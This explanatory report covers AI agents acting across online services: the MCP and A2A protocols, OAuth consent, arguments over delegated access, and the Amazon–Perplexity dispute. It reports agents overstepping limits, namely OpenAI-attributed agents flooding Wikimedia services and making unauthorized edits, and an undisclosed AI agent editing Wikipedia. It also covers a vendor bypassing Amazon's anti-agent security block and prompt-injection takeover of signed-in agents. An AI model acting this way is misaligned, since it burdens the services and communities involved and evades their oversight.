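# AI agents that act across many online services: shared protocols, access and accountability

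## How an AI agent acts on several services

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, either by calling tools (functions that other software makes available to it) or by operating web pages as a person would. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. A service is any online site, application or account on which an agent reads or acts. A platform agent belongs to the service itself. For example, an airline's booking assistant can change that airline's bookings but cannot act elsewhere. A user-authorised agent acts on a service with the account holder's permission, whether or not the service agrees, and can in principle act for the same user on different companies' services.

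People disagree about whether user-authorised agents should be free to do that. Much of the disagreement depends on what an agent sends to a service and how much of it the service can check.

### Data silos

A data silo is a body of data and functions that people can use only inside one company's product. Examples include a calendar that no other program can read and a loyalty account whose points can be spent only in the airline's app. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, a position paper from a machine-learning conference, Marro and Torr (2026) attribute silos partly to the cost of connecting services. Engineers have to match how each service stores its data, implement the business rules of both, handle errors, and redo part of the work whenever either side changes its software. Many connections are never built because maintaining them would cost more than the business they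 bring in, so silos can form even when no company wants them.

Services also gain from staying closed. A user will leave one service for a better one only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of switching, so an incumbent can keep customers even when a rival is better. Anything that makes switching easier, such as a way for users to take their contacts and history with them, reduces this advantage. The effect is strongest where each user's benefit grows with the number of other users, as in messaging, because a newcomer then needs many users as well as a good product. Marro and Torr base this argument on economic theory that goes back to Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro in 1985. They also cite studies of platform markets in which easier switching goes together with more customers leaving and stronger competition, though they acknowledge that some economists doubt the pattern holds everywhere.

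Contract terms add a further barrier, because many services forbid automated access in the conditions that every user accepts.

### A cancelled flight

Suppose an airline cancels Ana's flight to a meeting, and she asks her agent to get her there anyway. The agent reads her email to find the cancellation notice and the booking. It checks her calendar to see when she has to arrive, rebooks her with an airline that has a seat, and pays. Her hotel runs its own agent for guests, so Ana's agent asks that agent to move her stay.

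Suppose that each of these services belongs to a different company. Without an agent, Ana reads a date in one window and types it into another. The mail company and the hotel don't need an arrangement with each other, because Ana moves the information between them herself. For her agent to do this instead, it needs access to each company's service.

### Four routes to a service

An agent can reach a service through a connector that the agent's provider builds. The provider's engineers write code for one service, such as Ana's mail, and the agent uses it to search her inbox. The provider maintains that code and decides which services are worth the effort. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agent software, places hard-coded wrappers and vendor-specific plugins of this sort among the ad hoc methods that developers used before a common standard existed.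 With this method, ten agent providers that each want to reach a thousand services need ten thousand connectors in total.

Many services already publish an ordinary application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that other companies' programs may send. A language model can read the documentation and write the calling code itself. Marro and Torr point to RestGPT, a research system that parses an API's description and generates Python code to call it and reshape the reply, and to Gorilla, which looks up current documentation so that its calls stay correct when the interface changes. The generated code can run again without the model. This makes integration easier but doesn't change a service's incentive to lock users in. An agent can't use this method with an airline that publishes no booking API or gives access keys only to travel agencies.

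A shared protocol is a published set of message rules that any agent and any service can adopt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It defines how an agent discovers and uses the tools and data that a service offers. A service that runs one MCP server can receive requests from every agent that follows the protocol. The ten providers and thousand services in the earlier calculation would then need 1,010 implementations, one each. Someone other than the service can also run the server. Kumar and colleagues describe registries that track thousands of open-source MCP servers, which users and companies copy and run for themselves.

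Browser control works even when a service offers no interface for agents. The agent reads the page, from its code or from the screen image, then clicks, types and reads again. Programs have been automating websites for decades, but older scripts broke when a button moved, whereas an agent can look for the button. Marro and Torr report that agents' success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites that researchers set up for testing, rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, against 78.24% for people. They list products of this type from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft and Amazon. They conclude from these advances that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any interaction open to a human. The benchmark supports a narrower claim, because its sites have no reason to keep agents out and its scores therefore measure skill at navigation. The best agent also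 still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Marro and Torr acknowledge that browser control is slower than a direct API call.

An agent can reach different services by different routes. Ana's agent might use a connector for her mail, an API for her calendar, MCP for the airline and a browser for the payment page.

### The MCP sequence

MCP connects a client, which sits inside the application that runs the agent, to a server, which is a program that offers the tools of a service. The model picks a tool, and the client turns that choice into a message and sends it to the server.

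The first step, connecting to a server, changed in 2026. Under the November 2025 version, the client and server began with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities, and the server could then keep a session open. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of differences in the current specification, records the removal of both the handshake and sessions. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can send a discovery request to learn about the server beforehand, which every server must support, but this step is optional. The change mostly helps operators of large services, who can let any copy of their server answer any request.

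Next, the client requests the list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the tool's inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose the tool that fits Ana's request. The list may depend on her permissions, so that an agent allowed only to read bookings is not shown the tool for changing them.

Then comes the call. If the airline's server offers a tool for searching flights, the client's message might look like this (in real messages the fields inside `_meta` have longer names):

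```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "search_flights",
   "arguments": {"from": "VIE", "to": "LIS", "date": "2026-12-03"},
   "_meta": {"protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
             "clientInfo": {"name": "travel-agent", "version": "1.0"},
             "clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The server runs the search and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on these steps, also describes other outcomes. If the date is in the past, the server can return an error message in words, and the model can correct the date and try again. If the server needs something more, such as Ana's agreement to a higher fare, it marks the result as incomplete and attaches its question. The client then gets the answer and resends the original call with the answer included.

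Since the server keeps no session, a task that takes several calls needs a way to link them. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to supply each time it adds an item. An airline could treat a held seat in the same way. The identifier doesn't prove that the caller has a right to the basket or seat, so a server that requires sign-in should check this on every call.

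How much Ana sees of this depends on her agent provider. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. The specification clearly marks its obligations, and these are not among them. It also doesn't prescribe a particular way for users to take part. Tool results also create a risk of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction.

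### What the user approves

Nothing in that sequence proves that Ana agreed to any of it. For proof of permission MCP relies on OAuth, the web standard by which a user lets one application use an account at another without sharing the password. Four parties take part in the basic grant. Ana is the resource owner. Her agent's application is the client. The resource server holds what the client wants, in this case the calendar. An authorization server signs Ana in and issues the token, the credential that the client will present; the calendar company may run this server itself or leave it to another firm. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange in roughly this order:

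1. The client asks for calendar entries without a token. The calendar's server refuses and points to its authorization server, usually naming the scope that the request needs. A scope is an entry in the list of things a token permits, for example `calendar:read`.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is a web address under the client's control, from which the server fetches a description of the application.
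3. The client opens a browser page at the authorization server. Ana signs in there and sees a consent screen, which typically shows the application's name and the permissions it wants.
4. If she approves, the browser carries a short code back to the client. The client exchanges the code for an access token and, in doing so, presents a secret that it made at the start, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
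5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The token is a string of characters that the calendar's server uses to establish whom the client acts for, within which scopes, and for how long. According to an older version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the token identifies the user personally and lets the client act on the user's behalf. Each token is valid at only one server. The client must name the server it wants the token for, and an MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different server. Ana's calendar token therefore does not work at the airline. The same rules forbid a server to pass on tokens that were not meant for it, which matters when services act through one another.

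Ana's approval is broader than her request, though. She wants her agent to look at one day, but a scope such as `calendar:read` may let it read every entry, including her medical appointments. A scope for changing bookings may cover next month's holiday as well as the cancelled flight. Each service defines its own scopes, and the basic grant has no standard way to state Ana's purpose or a price limit. If the agent later needs more access, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers the old permissions and the new one.

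Not all MCP connections use OAuth. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and a server that runs on the user's own computer takes its credentials from that computer's settings. When the agent operates a website in a browser where Ana has already signed in, it receives no separate grant of access. It works in her session and can do whatever the site allows her to do.

### Handing work to another agent

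If the hotel offered a tool for changing reservations, Ana's agent could use it through MCP. The hotel runs an agent instead, so Ana's agent has to hand over the task without knowing how the hotel's agent will perform it. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the shared protocol for this. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the receiving agent as opaque, meaning that the caller learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plan. The receiving agent may well call MCP servers to do the task.

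The exchange begins with the Agent Card, a file that an agent publishes at a fixed location on its website. The card names the agent and the organisation behind it, and lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and how to authenticate. Ana's agent reads the hotel's card and finds, for example, a skill for changing a stay. It can also get cards from a registry or from settings that someone entered in advance.

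Ana's agent then sends the hotel's agent a message asking to move the booking one night later. The hotel's agent may answer a trivial request at once. Otherwise it opens a task with an identifier, and Ana's agent follows the task's state. A task can be submitted, working, or paused because the hotel's agent needs more information or further authentication. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the later night costs more, the task pauses for input until Ana's agent replies. Her agent can learn of such changes by asking repeatedly, holding a connection open, or giving the hotel's agent an address to send updates to.

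When the task is complete, Ana's agent receives what the task produced, in this case the new confirmation. A2A calls this output an artifact. Ana's agent does not see whether the hotel's agent looked up a price, asked a clerk or passed the job to another company's agent.

### Versions and stewards

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. In November 2026, the project adopted a fixed timetable of releases in March and September. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next release. Features that the maintainers mark for removal stay in the specification for at least twelve months. A2A reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

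Each protocol began at a single company, and both now belong to the same foundation. Google published A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, took it over that June (Linux Foundation, 2025). In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Block and others joined the Linux Foundation in setting up the Agentic AI Foundation within it, and MCP moved there. A2A followed on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). Common protocols are meant to spare businesses from building each connection separately (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

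A2A and MCP have fairly distinct roles, though the division is less tidy than the official summaries suggest. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* assigns communication across organisational boundaries to A2A and access to "internal tools and data sources" to MCP. But MCP can also cross those boundaries. Its specification provides for remote servers and allows a user to authorise access at another company, and Ana's agent crosses an organisational boundary every time it calls the airline.

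At the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Automated build systems download such packages repeatedly, so the figure shows that software teams have adopted the protocol but is weak evidence of how many people use agents across services such as email and airline booking. A2A counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but supporting the protocol does not mean accepting tasks from strangers' agents.

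### Who is acting, what it may do, and who answers for it

Before the airline sells Ana's agent a seat, it might want to know which agent is asking, what Ana has allowed it to do, and who is responsible if the booking turns out wrong. The protocols cover permission most fully. A token with scopes states what the client may do, and the server can check it on every request. How useful this is depends on how narrowly the service defines its scopes. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents that, in Google's own A2A interface, the scopes that let a client read the state of a task also let it delete a notification setting, and one of them covers the whole cloud platform.

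Services have weaker ways to check which agent is calling. The sender supplies the name and version in the `clientInfo` field above, and the protocol does not verify them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells developers to use the field for display and logging and to keep it out of security decisions, since any program could fill in the name of Ana's agent. The OAuth step provides better evidence when the client registers with a web address, because control of the address ties the software to whoever runs that site. A2A 1.0 adds a way to verify signatures on Agent Cards, which can help Ana's agent check the hotel's card but does not help the hotel identify the caller. In the browser, the airline may see only Ana's signed-in session. None of these methods provides a full agent identifier, which is a verifiable label showing which agent is acting, who runs it and, where disclosed,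 for whom it acts.

The message sequences don't determine who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose Ana's agent misreads her calendar and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The airline can show that the agent held a valid token, and its logs may show the exact date the agent sent. MCP also reserves fields for trace identifiers that link related requests across systems. An investigator could therefore assemble an audit trail, the records from which someone can later reconstruct an action and its authorisation. Accountability also requires that one party be obliged to explain its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. Tokens and Agent Cards don't create that relationship. Whether Ana, her agent provider or the airline pays for the ticket depends on their contracts and the law.

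## The case for letting users send an agent to any service they may use

Ana may read her mail, change her booking and pay with her card. Some people think this means her agent may do the same things for her, because the agent is just the way she chooses to use the permission she has. They also predict that services will struggle to keep agents out, and believe it would be wrong for services to try without good reason.

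### Universal interoperability

Marro and Torr, who made the prediction, define universal interoperability as the ability of any two digital services to exchange data, use each other's functions and coordinate work through AI-built adapters. The services may publish APIs or only web pages for people. An adapter converts one service's output into input that another can use. A language model builds it when someone needs it, after working out which fields correspond, such as one company's "departure" and another's "outbound date".

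Earlier methods needed more preparation. Semantic Web projects required people to agree on shared vocabularies, and API standards still depend on someone defining an interface in advance. Marro and Torr write that agents reduce weeks of engineering to a handful of prompts, but they report no measurement of that saving.

If connecting services costs almost nothing, a closed interface no longer protects an incumbent. A new calendar company could import a customer's old entries on the first day, and the customer could keep using both calendars. Marro and Torr expect particular gains for organisations with old software and few engineers, such as non-profits and local administrations. They also argue that agents could move a user's data now, whereas legislation takes years to arrive and covers only narrow areas. The EU, for example, requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones and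 lets people export their personal data.

Marro and Torr call this shift "inevitable" because browser control needs no API, but the countermeasures they list give reason for doubt. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, already sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. Services could also plant false data or make CAPTCHAs, the tests that distinguish people from programs, harder for everyone. Even if an agent can operate any page, these measures may make it too unreliable to use on sites that adopt them.

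In response to the worry about costs, they also accept that agents should respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. But many of those contracts forbid automated access, so an agent that complied with them all would have to stay out of many services. Whether a user should be able to send an agent despite such a term is a moral and political question that the agent's technical ability does not settle.

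### The delegation argument

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) is by Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, mostly academics in philosophy, law and computer science, including the philosopher Seth Lazar. They believe that access to services has replaced skill as the main limit on agents. As an example of services' resistance, they cite a threat by the head of product at the social network X to ban users who experiment with automated access.

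Their argument runs as follows:

1. The user is entitled to use the service. Ana has an account with the airline and may change her booking.
2. People can exercise an entitlement through an authorised delegate. The delegate claims no entitlement of its own and is only the means by which they use theirs.
3. An AI agent is a delegate of this kind if it stays within the scope the user authorised, serves her purposes and observes the limits that bind her. If the airline lets each customer hold one seat, Ana's agent may hold one seat.
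4. Blocking the agent therefore blocks the user, so there should be a strong presumption against it.

They support the second step with an example from medical ethics. When a patient cannot make decisions, a surrogate makes them with the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignores the surrogate also ignores the patient. They also draw on agency law, which governs people who act for others. It imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience on the delegate and determines when the delegate has exceeded their authority.

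The medical example is stronger than Ana's case because the patient has no other way to decide, whereas Ana can change her flight herself, though it would take her an evening. The comparison fits best where a user cannot manage a website alone. For everyone else, Pattison and colleagues rely more on the claim that an agent is a tool, like a browser: "The entitlement remains the user's; only the mode of exercise changes." They argue that a service should not make access depend on which tool the user picks.

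A critic can also question what the first step establishes, since Ana's right to use the airline's website comes largely from the airline's terms. If those terms allow only personal use, the airline can reply that she never had a right to send an agent and has lost nothing. A gym makes the same distinction when it admits a member but not the friend she sends in her place. A supporter must then argue that a service may not define access so narrowly without a good reason. The delegation argument therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof to the service, which must justify its refusal, and the outcome depends on which justifications count.

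### Human delegates and private benefit

Services may forbid users to share their access with other people. Pattison and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify refusing a user's AI agent, because a human delegate may get something he would otherwise have had to pay for. A friend who borrows a newspaper login reads the paper for free, and the newspaper may lose a subscriber. An AI agent gains nothing from the articles and would never have bought a subscription.

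This is true of the software, but a company usually runs it and may benefit from the access. One example is Perplexity, the AI company that Amazon sued over shopping by the assistant in its Comet browser. Perplexity first offered Comet only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. The assistant may send a screenshot or a copy of the page's code to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity told the court that it uses this material only to complete the task and find software errors, and deletes it within 30 days.

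Charging users for an agent does not by itself refute the reply. A paid secretary also earns money by using an employer's accounts, such as one with an airline, and nobody thinks the airline is owed the secretary's wage. The concern is that Amazon loses customers, and Perplexity's subscription income does not show that it lost any.

However, a service can also sell access to the agent provider. Pattison and colleagues describe publishers that sell AI companies the right to fetch current articles when a user asks a question. If the provider's agents collect the same articles through users' accounts, the provider may not buy that right. The reply is therefore weakest where a service already charges companies for machine access, and stronger for something like Ana's flight change, which only Ana would pay for.

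Pattison and colleagues say that an agent which also gathers training data for its provider exceeds its delegated scope and wrongs the user. They are right, but the service cannot easily detect the breach. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, explains that in the vast majority of AI browsers the model runs on the model provider's servers. Most of what the agent sees goes there, and the service cannot observe what happens to it afterwards. The service therefore has to rely on the provider's promise that the agent takes no private benefit.

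The reply also has an unstated consequence. A daughter who books a flight for her father gains no private benefit and takes no customer from the airline. If private benefit is the reason to exclude human delegates, she should be free to use his account too. A service that still objects must have other reasons, such as the risk of shared passwords or doubt about who made a purchase, and some of those reasons apply equally to AI agents.

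### Browsers, screen readers and ad blockers

Technical standards call a browser a "user agent", and Educated Guesswork bases its case for AI browsers on that idea. A website sends information, and the user's chosen software controls how it appears. The user can enlarge the text, translate it or hide parts of it without asking the site. On this view, an AI agent is one more browser feature. Someone who installs the AI browser Comet and sends it to Amazon has chosen its way of shopping over Amazon's page of sponsored products.

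Pattison and colleagues add that the law has long protected ad blockers and screen readers, which turn a page into speech or braille. Some people cannot use a site without a screen reader, so the site's preferred presentation should not always prevail. And if users may block advertisements even though the site loses income, lost advertising cannot by itself justify a ban on agents. But Educated Guesswork notes that the publisher Axel Springer contested ad blocking too, suing the ad-blocking company Eyeo on copyright grounds.

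All three comparisons work better for reading than for acting. A screen reader waits for the user to press a button, but an agent may decide which button to press, and may buy the wrong ticket. The comparison with browsers also assumes that the user directs the software. Educated Guesswork points out that an AI browser's maker could send its own instructions to the browser, which would carry them out from the user's computer with her credentials, whether or not she had asked for anything. Perplexity has not done this, as far as the essay's author knows, but the possibility means that a request from Ana's computer does not prove that she wanted it.

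Amazon's lawyer made a related point in court, saying that everything stops if someone cuts the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer. Educated Guesswork answers that a company could put a smaller model on the user's machine, so the agent would work without the connection. That is a good reply to an argument about where the computing happens, but it doesn't remove the worry about control. As the essay acknowledges, the company could still change a local model through software updates.

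### Transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues add two principles to delegation that address some of the weaknesses above. They do not ask services to admit every program that claims to act for a user.

Services should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Otherwise a user whose agent works badly on a site cannot tell whether the agent is poor or the site is secretly slowing it down, so she has no basis for switching to a competitor. Agents should also identify themselves and the people who authorised them. Otherwise a service cannot tell an agent with valid login details from a malicious bot. Where people may browse anonymously, an agent should be able to show that someone authorised it without naming that person.

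Proportional restriction limits the reasons for which a service may refuse. A restriction must respond to a concrete risk, shown by past incidents or by safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. It must then pass a three-part test from constitutional law:

- It is suited to its aim.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve that aim.
- Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

An airline might block all agents because their fare searches slow down its website. The block would suit its aim, since it would reduce the load, but it would fail the second part if a limit on searches per account would work as well. If no limit would work as well, the airline must still show that the reduced load is worth what its customers lose. Services told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times a person's traffic. But much of the present load comes from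 programs collecting training data, which the proposal would not protect. On websites that use Cloudflare, those programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025.

Other legitimate reasons to restrict agents include fraud, safety, the privacy of other people and the wish to keep a support group for humans only. A service may not restrict agents to lock in customers or protect its own agent from competition. Advertising is less settled. Pattison and colleagues say that protecting advertising income "may also turn out to be illegitimate", but they allow cost-based restrictions if agents threaten independent publishers before new sources of income develop. A publisher and an agent provider could therefore both cite the principle in a dispute over the same block.

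Someone also has to apply the test. The service holds most of the evidence about fraud and server load, and it may have a commercial reason to exaggerate both. Pattison and colleagues want lawmakers to set common rules for identification and disclosure, and they suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat secretly blocking agents as deception. They acknowledge that the Commission could not simply declare a general right of agent access.

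### Perplexity and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Perplexity argues for this access on the grounds of consumer choice. In a public post in November 2025, it accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. It says Amazon resists agents because of advertising, and that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads Amazon shows, according to The Indian Express. It also told the appeals court that a Comet user's visit to Amazon is no more a visit by Perplexity than a Safari user's visit is one by Apple.

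Perplexity has not followed the transparency principle, though. Amazon (2025) demanded that it stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and identify its agents. Perplexity answered in court that Comet sends much the same browser label as Edge, Brave and Opera, that no law requires a different one, and that Amazon wanted the label in order to block the assistant. Browser makers have long copied each other's labels to avoid worse treatment by websites, as Educated Guesswork describes. But Amazon cannot tell from an ordinary browser label whether a person or an agent is shopping. Thubron reports in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent* that Amazon also pointed out that food delivery apps and online travel agencies identify themselves when they order or book for customers. The dispute shows why Pattison and colleagues need their principles to operate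 together, since an agent provider has little reason to label its agents if services remain free to block whatever carries the label.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, supported Perplexity in court together with Mozilla and three other groups. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that the user, not the toolmaker, is the one visiting Amazon, a view the appeals court largely accepted in August 2026. The groups warn that the opposite rule would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses information on their websites, allowing a site to forbid password managers and screen readers. They note that in 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook's pages looked.

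EFF also argues that blocking independent agents could raise prices. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an independent agent can compare shops. Airlines have sued fare comparison services for years. Citing work by the legal scholar Charles Duan, EFF says that undermining those services let airlines raise some fares by more than 20 per cent, at an estimated cost to consumers of $7.3 billion a year. These figures concern airfares and older tools, so they are only indirect evidence of what blocking AI agents would cost consumers.

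Unlike Pattison and colleagues, EFF doesn't claim that Ana has a general right to send an agent into her airline account. Its argument concerns the reach of an anti-hacking law, and much of it relies on the fact that anyone can view most Amazon pages without an account. EFF goes further than Pattison and colleagues on public pages, where it defends automated collection by journalists, researchers and businesses, even if no user has delegated anything. Pattison and colleagues would let services block collectors that fail to identify themselves and the people they act for.

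## The case for letting services refuse agents

Ana can authorize her agent to act for her, but she may not be entitled to make the airline accept it. The airline runs the servers, deals with the complaints when a booking goes wrong, and may earn money from what people see on its pages. Amazon, which has put the services' view most plainly, wants applications that buy things for customers from other businesses to operate openly and to "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". It says food delivery apps already treat restaurants this way.

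Many defenders of agents accept the demand for openness. The demand to respect a refusal goes further, because it would let a service turn away an agent that has identified itself and done nothing wrong. An objection to agents supports exclusion only if it would still apply to one that names its provider, keeps to a rate limit, never handles a password and makes no more mistakes than its user would. Otherwise, it supports only limits on rate or type of action, or a requirement that agents identify themselves.

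### Freedom to choose business partners

A company that builds a shop can normally decide whom it deals with, without giving a reason. If Amazon has to admit Perplexity's Comet, it takes on a business relationship it never negotiated and must handle complaints about software it can't repair. For example, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent to Perplexity as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing users' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for the customers. He says Perplexity agreed to stop but later began sending agents into customers' own accounts without telling Amazon.

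The comparison with delivery apps fits that earlier product better than it fits Comet. A delivery company takes the order and sends a courier, so the restaurant deals with the company. A Comet user orders through her own account, and Amazon ships to her as it would to any customer. She is more like a diner who asks a personal assistant to phone in her order, and few restaurants would claim a right to approve the assistant. Amazon can answer that a single company directing many customers' purchases has far more influence than one assistant. That is a good reason to want to know who the company is and to set conditions, but a weaker reason to refuse it outright.

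Pattison and colleagues list LinkedIn, eBay, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* alongside Amazon as companies whose terms restrict automated access. Some of the clauses they describe forbid bots, while others forbid scraping, sharing login details or using content for machine learning. A ban on bots stops every agent regardless of what it does, but a ban on machine learning need not affect an agent that changes a flight.

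Ownership gives a service a reason to refuse even a well-behaved agent. The same reason applies to almost anything else, including a screen reader, so defenders of the ownership argument need to limit it. Competition could provide a limit, since customers who want to use agents can leave a shop that bars them. Some shops seem to be choosing differently from Amazon. The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars* reports that Google has been recruiting Shopify, Etsy and Wayfair to a shared protocol for shopping agents. *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, from the market research firm eMarketer, suggests that smaller shops may welcome agents whose visits turn into sales, even at the risk of a race to the bottom on price. An Amazon executive quoted by Retail Dive also expects the company to "find ways to partner" with agents.

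Competition works less well where customers find it hard to leave. An agent could make leaving easier, so a service that refuses agents also makes it less likely to lose customers over that refusal. The freedom to refuse is therefore easier to defend for a small shop with many rivals than for a dominant one.

### Server load

Pattison and colleagues report that an agent generates 20 times as much traffic as a person for one query. The figure is secondhand, from services that have an interest in restricting agents, and no public measurement seems to confirm it.

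The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, published firmer figures in October 2026, which are reported in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Agents that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI made millions of requests to its public APIs, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, through which anyone can search Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia believes this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), an article on a little-known news site that cites Wikimedia's incident report. Fortune (2026) describes a smaller case, in which agents requested a single news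 page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times.

These figures are counts, but they don't show how much of the outage the agents caused. Wikimedia also believes that OpenAI itself operated the agents. The figures are therefore evidence of what a laboratory's badly supervised agents can do to a public service, but little evidence of how much Ana's flight change would burden a service. An older figure has the same limitation. Pattison and colleagues recount that in 2000 a US court ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay when its crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. That crawler was not acting for individual eBay customers.

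An agent that keeps to a rate limit avoids this objection, and Wikimedia asks for little more. It wants AI companies to run systems that site owners "can easily identify", so that the owners can choose how those systems use their sites. The Wikimedia Foundation already has rules on how programs label themselves, use its APIs and follow robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages of a website programs may fetch.

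A service can enforce a rate limit only if it can tell which requests come from the same source. An airline can count requests per account, but on a free query service that requires no sign-in, an agent that keeps changing its network address looks like many visitors. For such a service, a broad block on unidentified agents may be the mildest measure that works.

### Fraud detection and credentials

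Services used to spot automated visitors by the browser's label, the reputation of the network address, traces of automation software and request rates that no person could reach. Pattison and colleagues, who favour access for agents, describe how agents weaken these signals. An agent in a signed-in browser can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots. Criminals can use the same software to impersonate customers. If a thief steals Ana's airline password and has an agent spend her loyalty points, the airline may see much the same activity as if Ana had sent the agent herself. The old warning signs therefore become less useful to the airline as more customers use unlabelled agents.

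Kaba alleges that Amazon introduced a security measure against Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that bypassed it. Amazon then had to trace and restrict the agent again. He calls the costs significant but gives no amount. He also objects that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon has made a similar complaint about Muse, Meta's assistant, which it blocked in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials.

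Both providers dispute this. PPC Land reports that, according to Perplexity's technical specifications, login details stay on the user's device, and Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon can't easily verify either claim from outside. Protecting passwords also doesn't help if a malicious page takes control of an agent that is already signed in. But a service that doesn't offer agents access through OAuth is partly responsible for agents handling passwords.

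Fraud is a strong reason to require identification and to limit what agents may do. The airline could let agents search freely, ask Ana to confirm each purchase, and prevent any agent from changing the email address on her account. To justify blocking agents completely because of fraud, the airline would have to show that limits like these don't work.

### Advertising and the designed page

Amazon earned $19.8 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to eMarketer. Shopping agents could reduce that revenue, because an agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle has no use for a sponsored listing and its clicks reveal little about how people shop. The loss is still mostly a prediction, and eMarketer notes that few consumers shop through agents. It expects Amazon's advertising revenue to reach $83.34 billion in 2026. The Daily Upside puts the 2025 figure at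 roughly $68 billion. Amazon has also argued that it must filter out AI-generated views before charging advertisers. This filtering would be much easier if agents identified themselves.

Amazon also wants to protect its shopping pages. Kaba writes that the store uses reviews, delivery speed, return rates and each customer's history to help people find products, and that Comet may miss the best price or delivery method. For example, Comet doesn't let customers add an item to an existing delivery. The executive quoted by Retail Dive complained that agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. These problems hurt customers first, who can stop using a bad agent, and Amazon could reduce them by giving agents accurate data. Digital Commerce 360 quotes Perplexity as responding that Amazon cares more about "upsells and confusing offers". Both companies may have a point, since useful delivery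 options and sponsored results appear on the same pages.

Lost advertising revenue is a reason for services to refuse even well-behaved agents, since an agent can follow every rule and still ignore the advertisements. How strong this reason is depends on how the service makes money. Amazon still makes money when an agent buys something, but a free news site funded by advertising may earn nothing from an agent's visit and could fail if most of its readers sent agents. Even then, the site could charge for agent access instead of forbidding it, if the fee covers the loss and the site can identify who should pay.

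Services might respond in ways that are worse for users. Experts told The Daily Upside that platforms could admit agents and then adjust prices to counter their bargain hunting, or ban outside agents and make customers use the platform's own. Requiring customers to use the platform's own agent would undermine any claim that the ban protects them from automated shopping.

### Communities meant for people

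Wikipedia carries no advertising and sells nothing to its readers, so commercial motives don't explain why its volunteers turned an agent away. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia, an account called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create articles on English-language Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed on its user page that an AI agent operated it. The agent used Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously.

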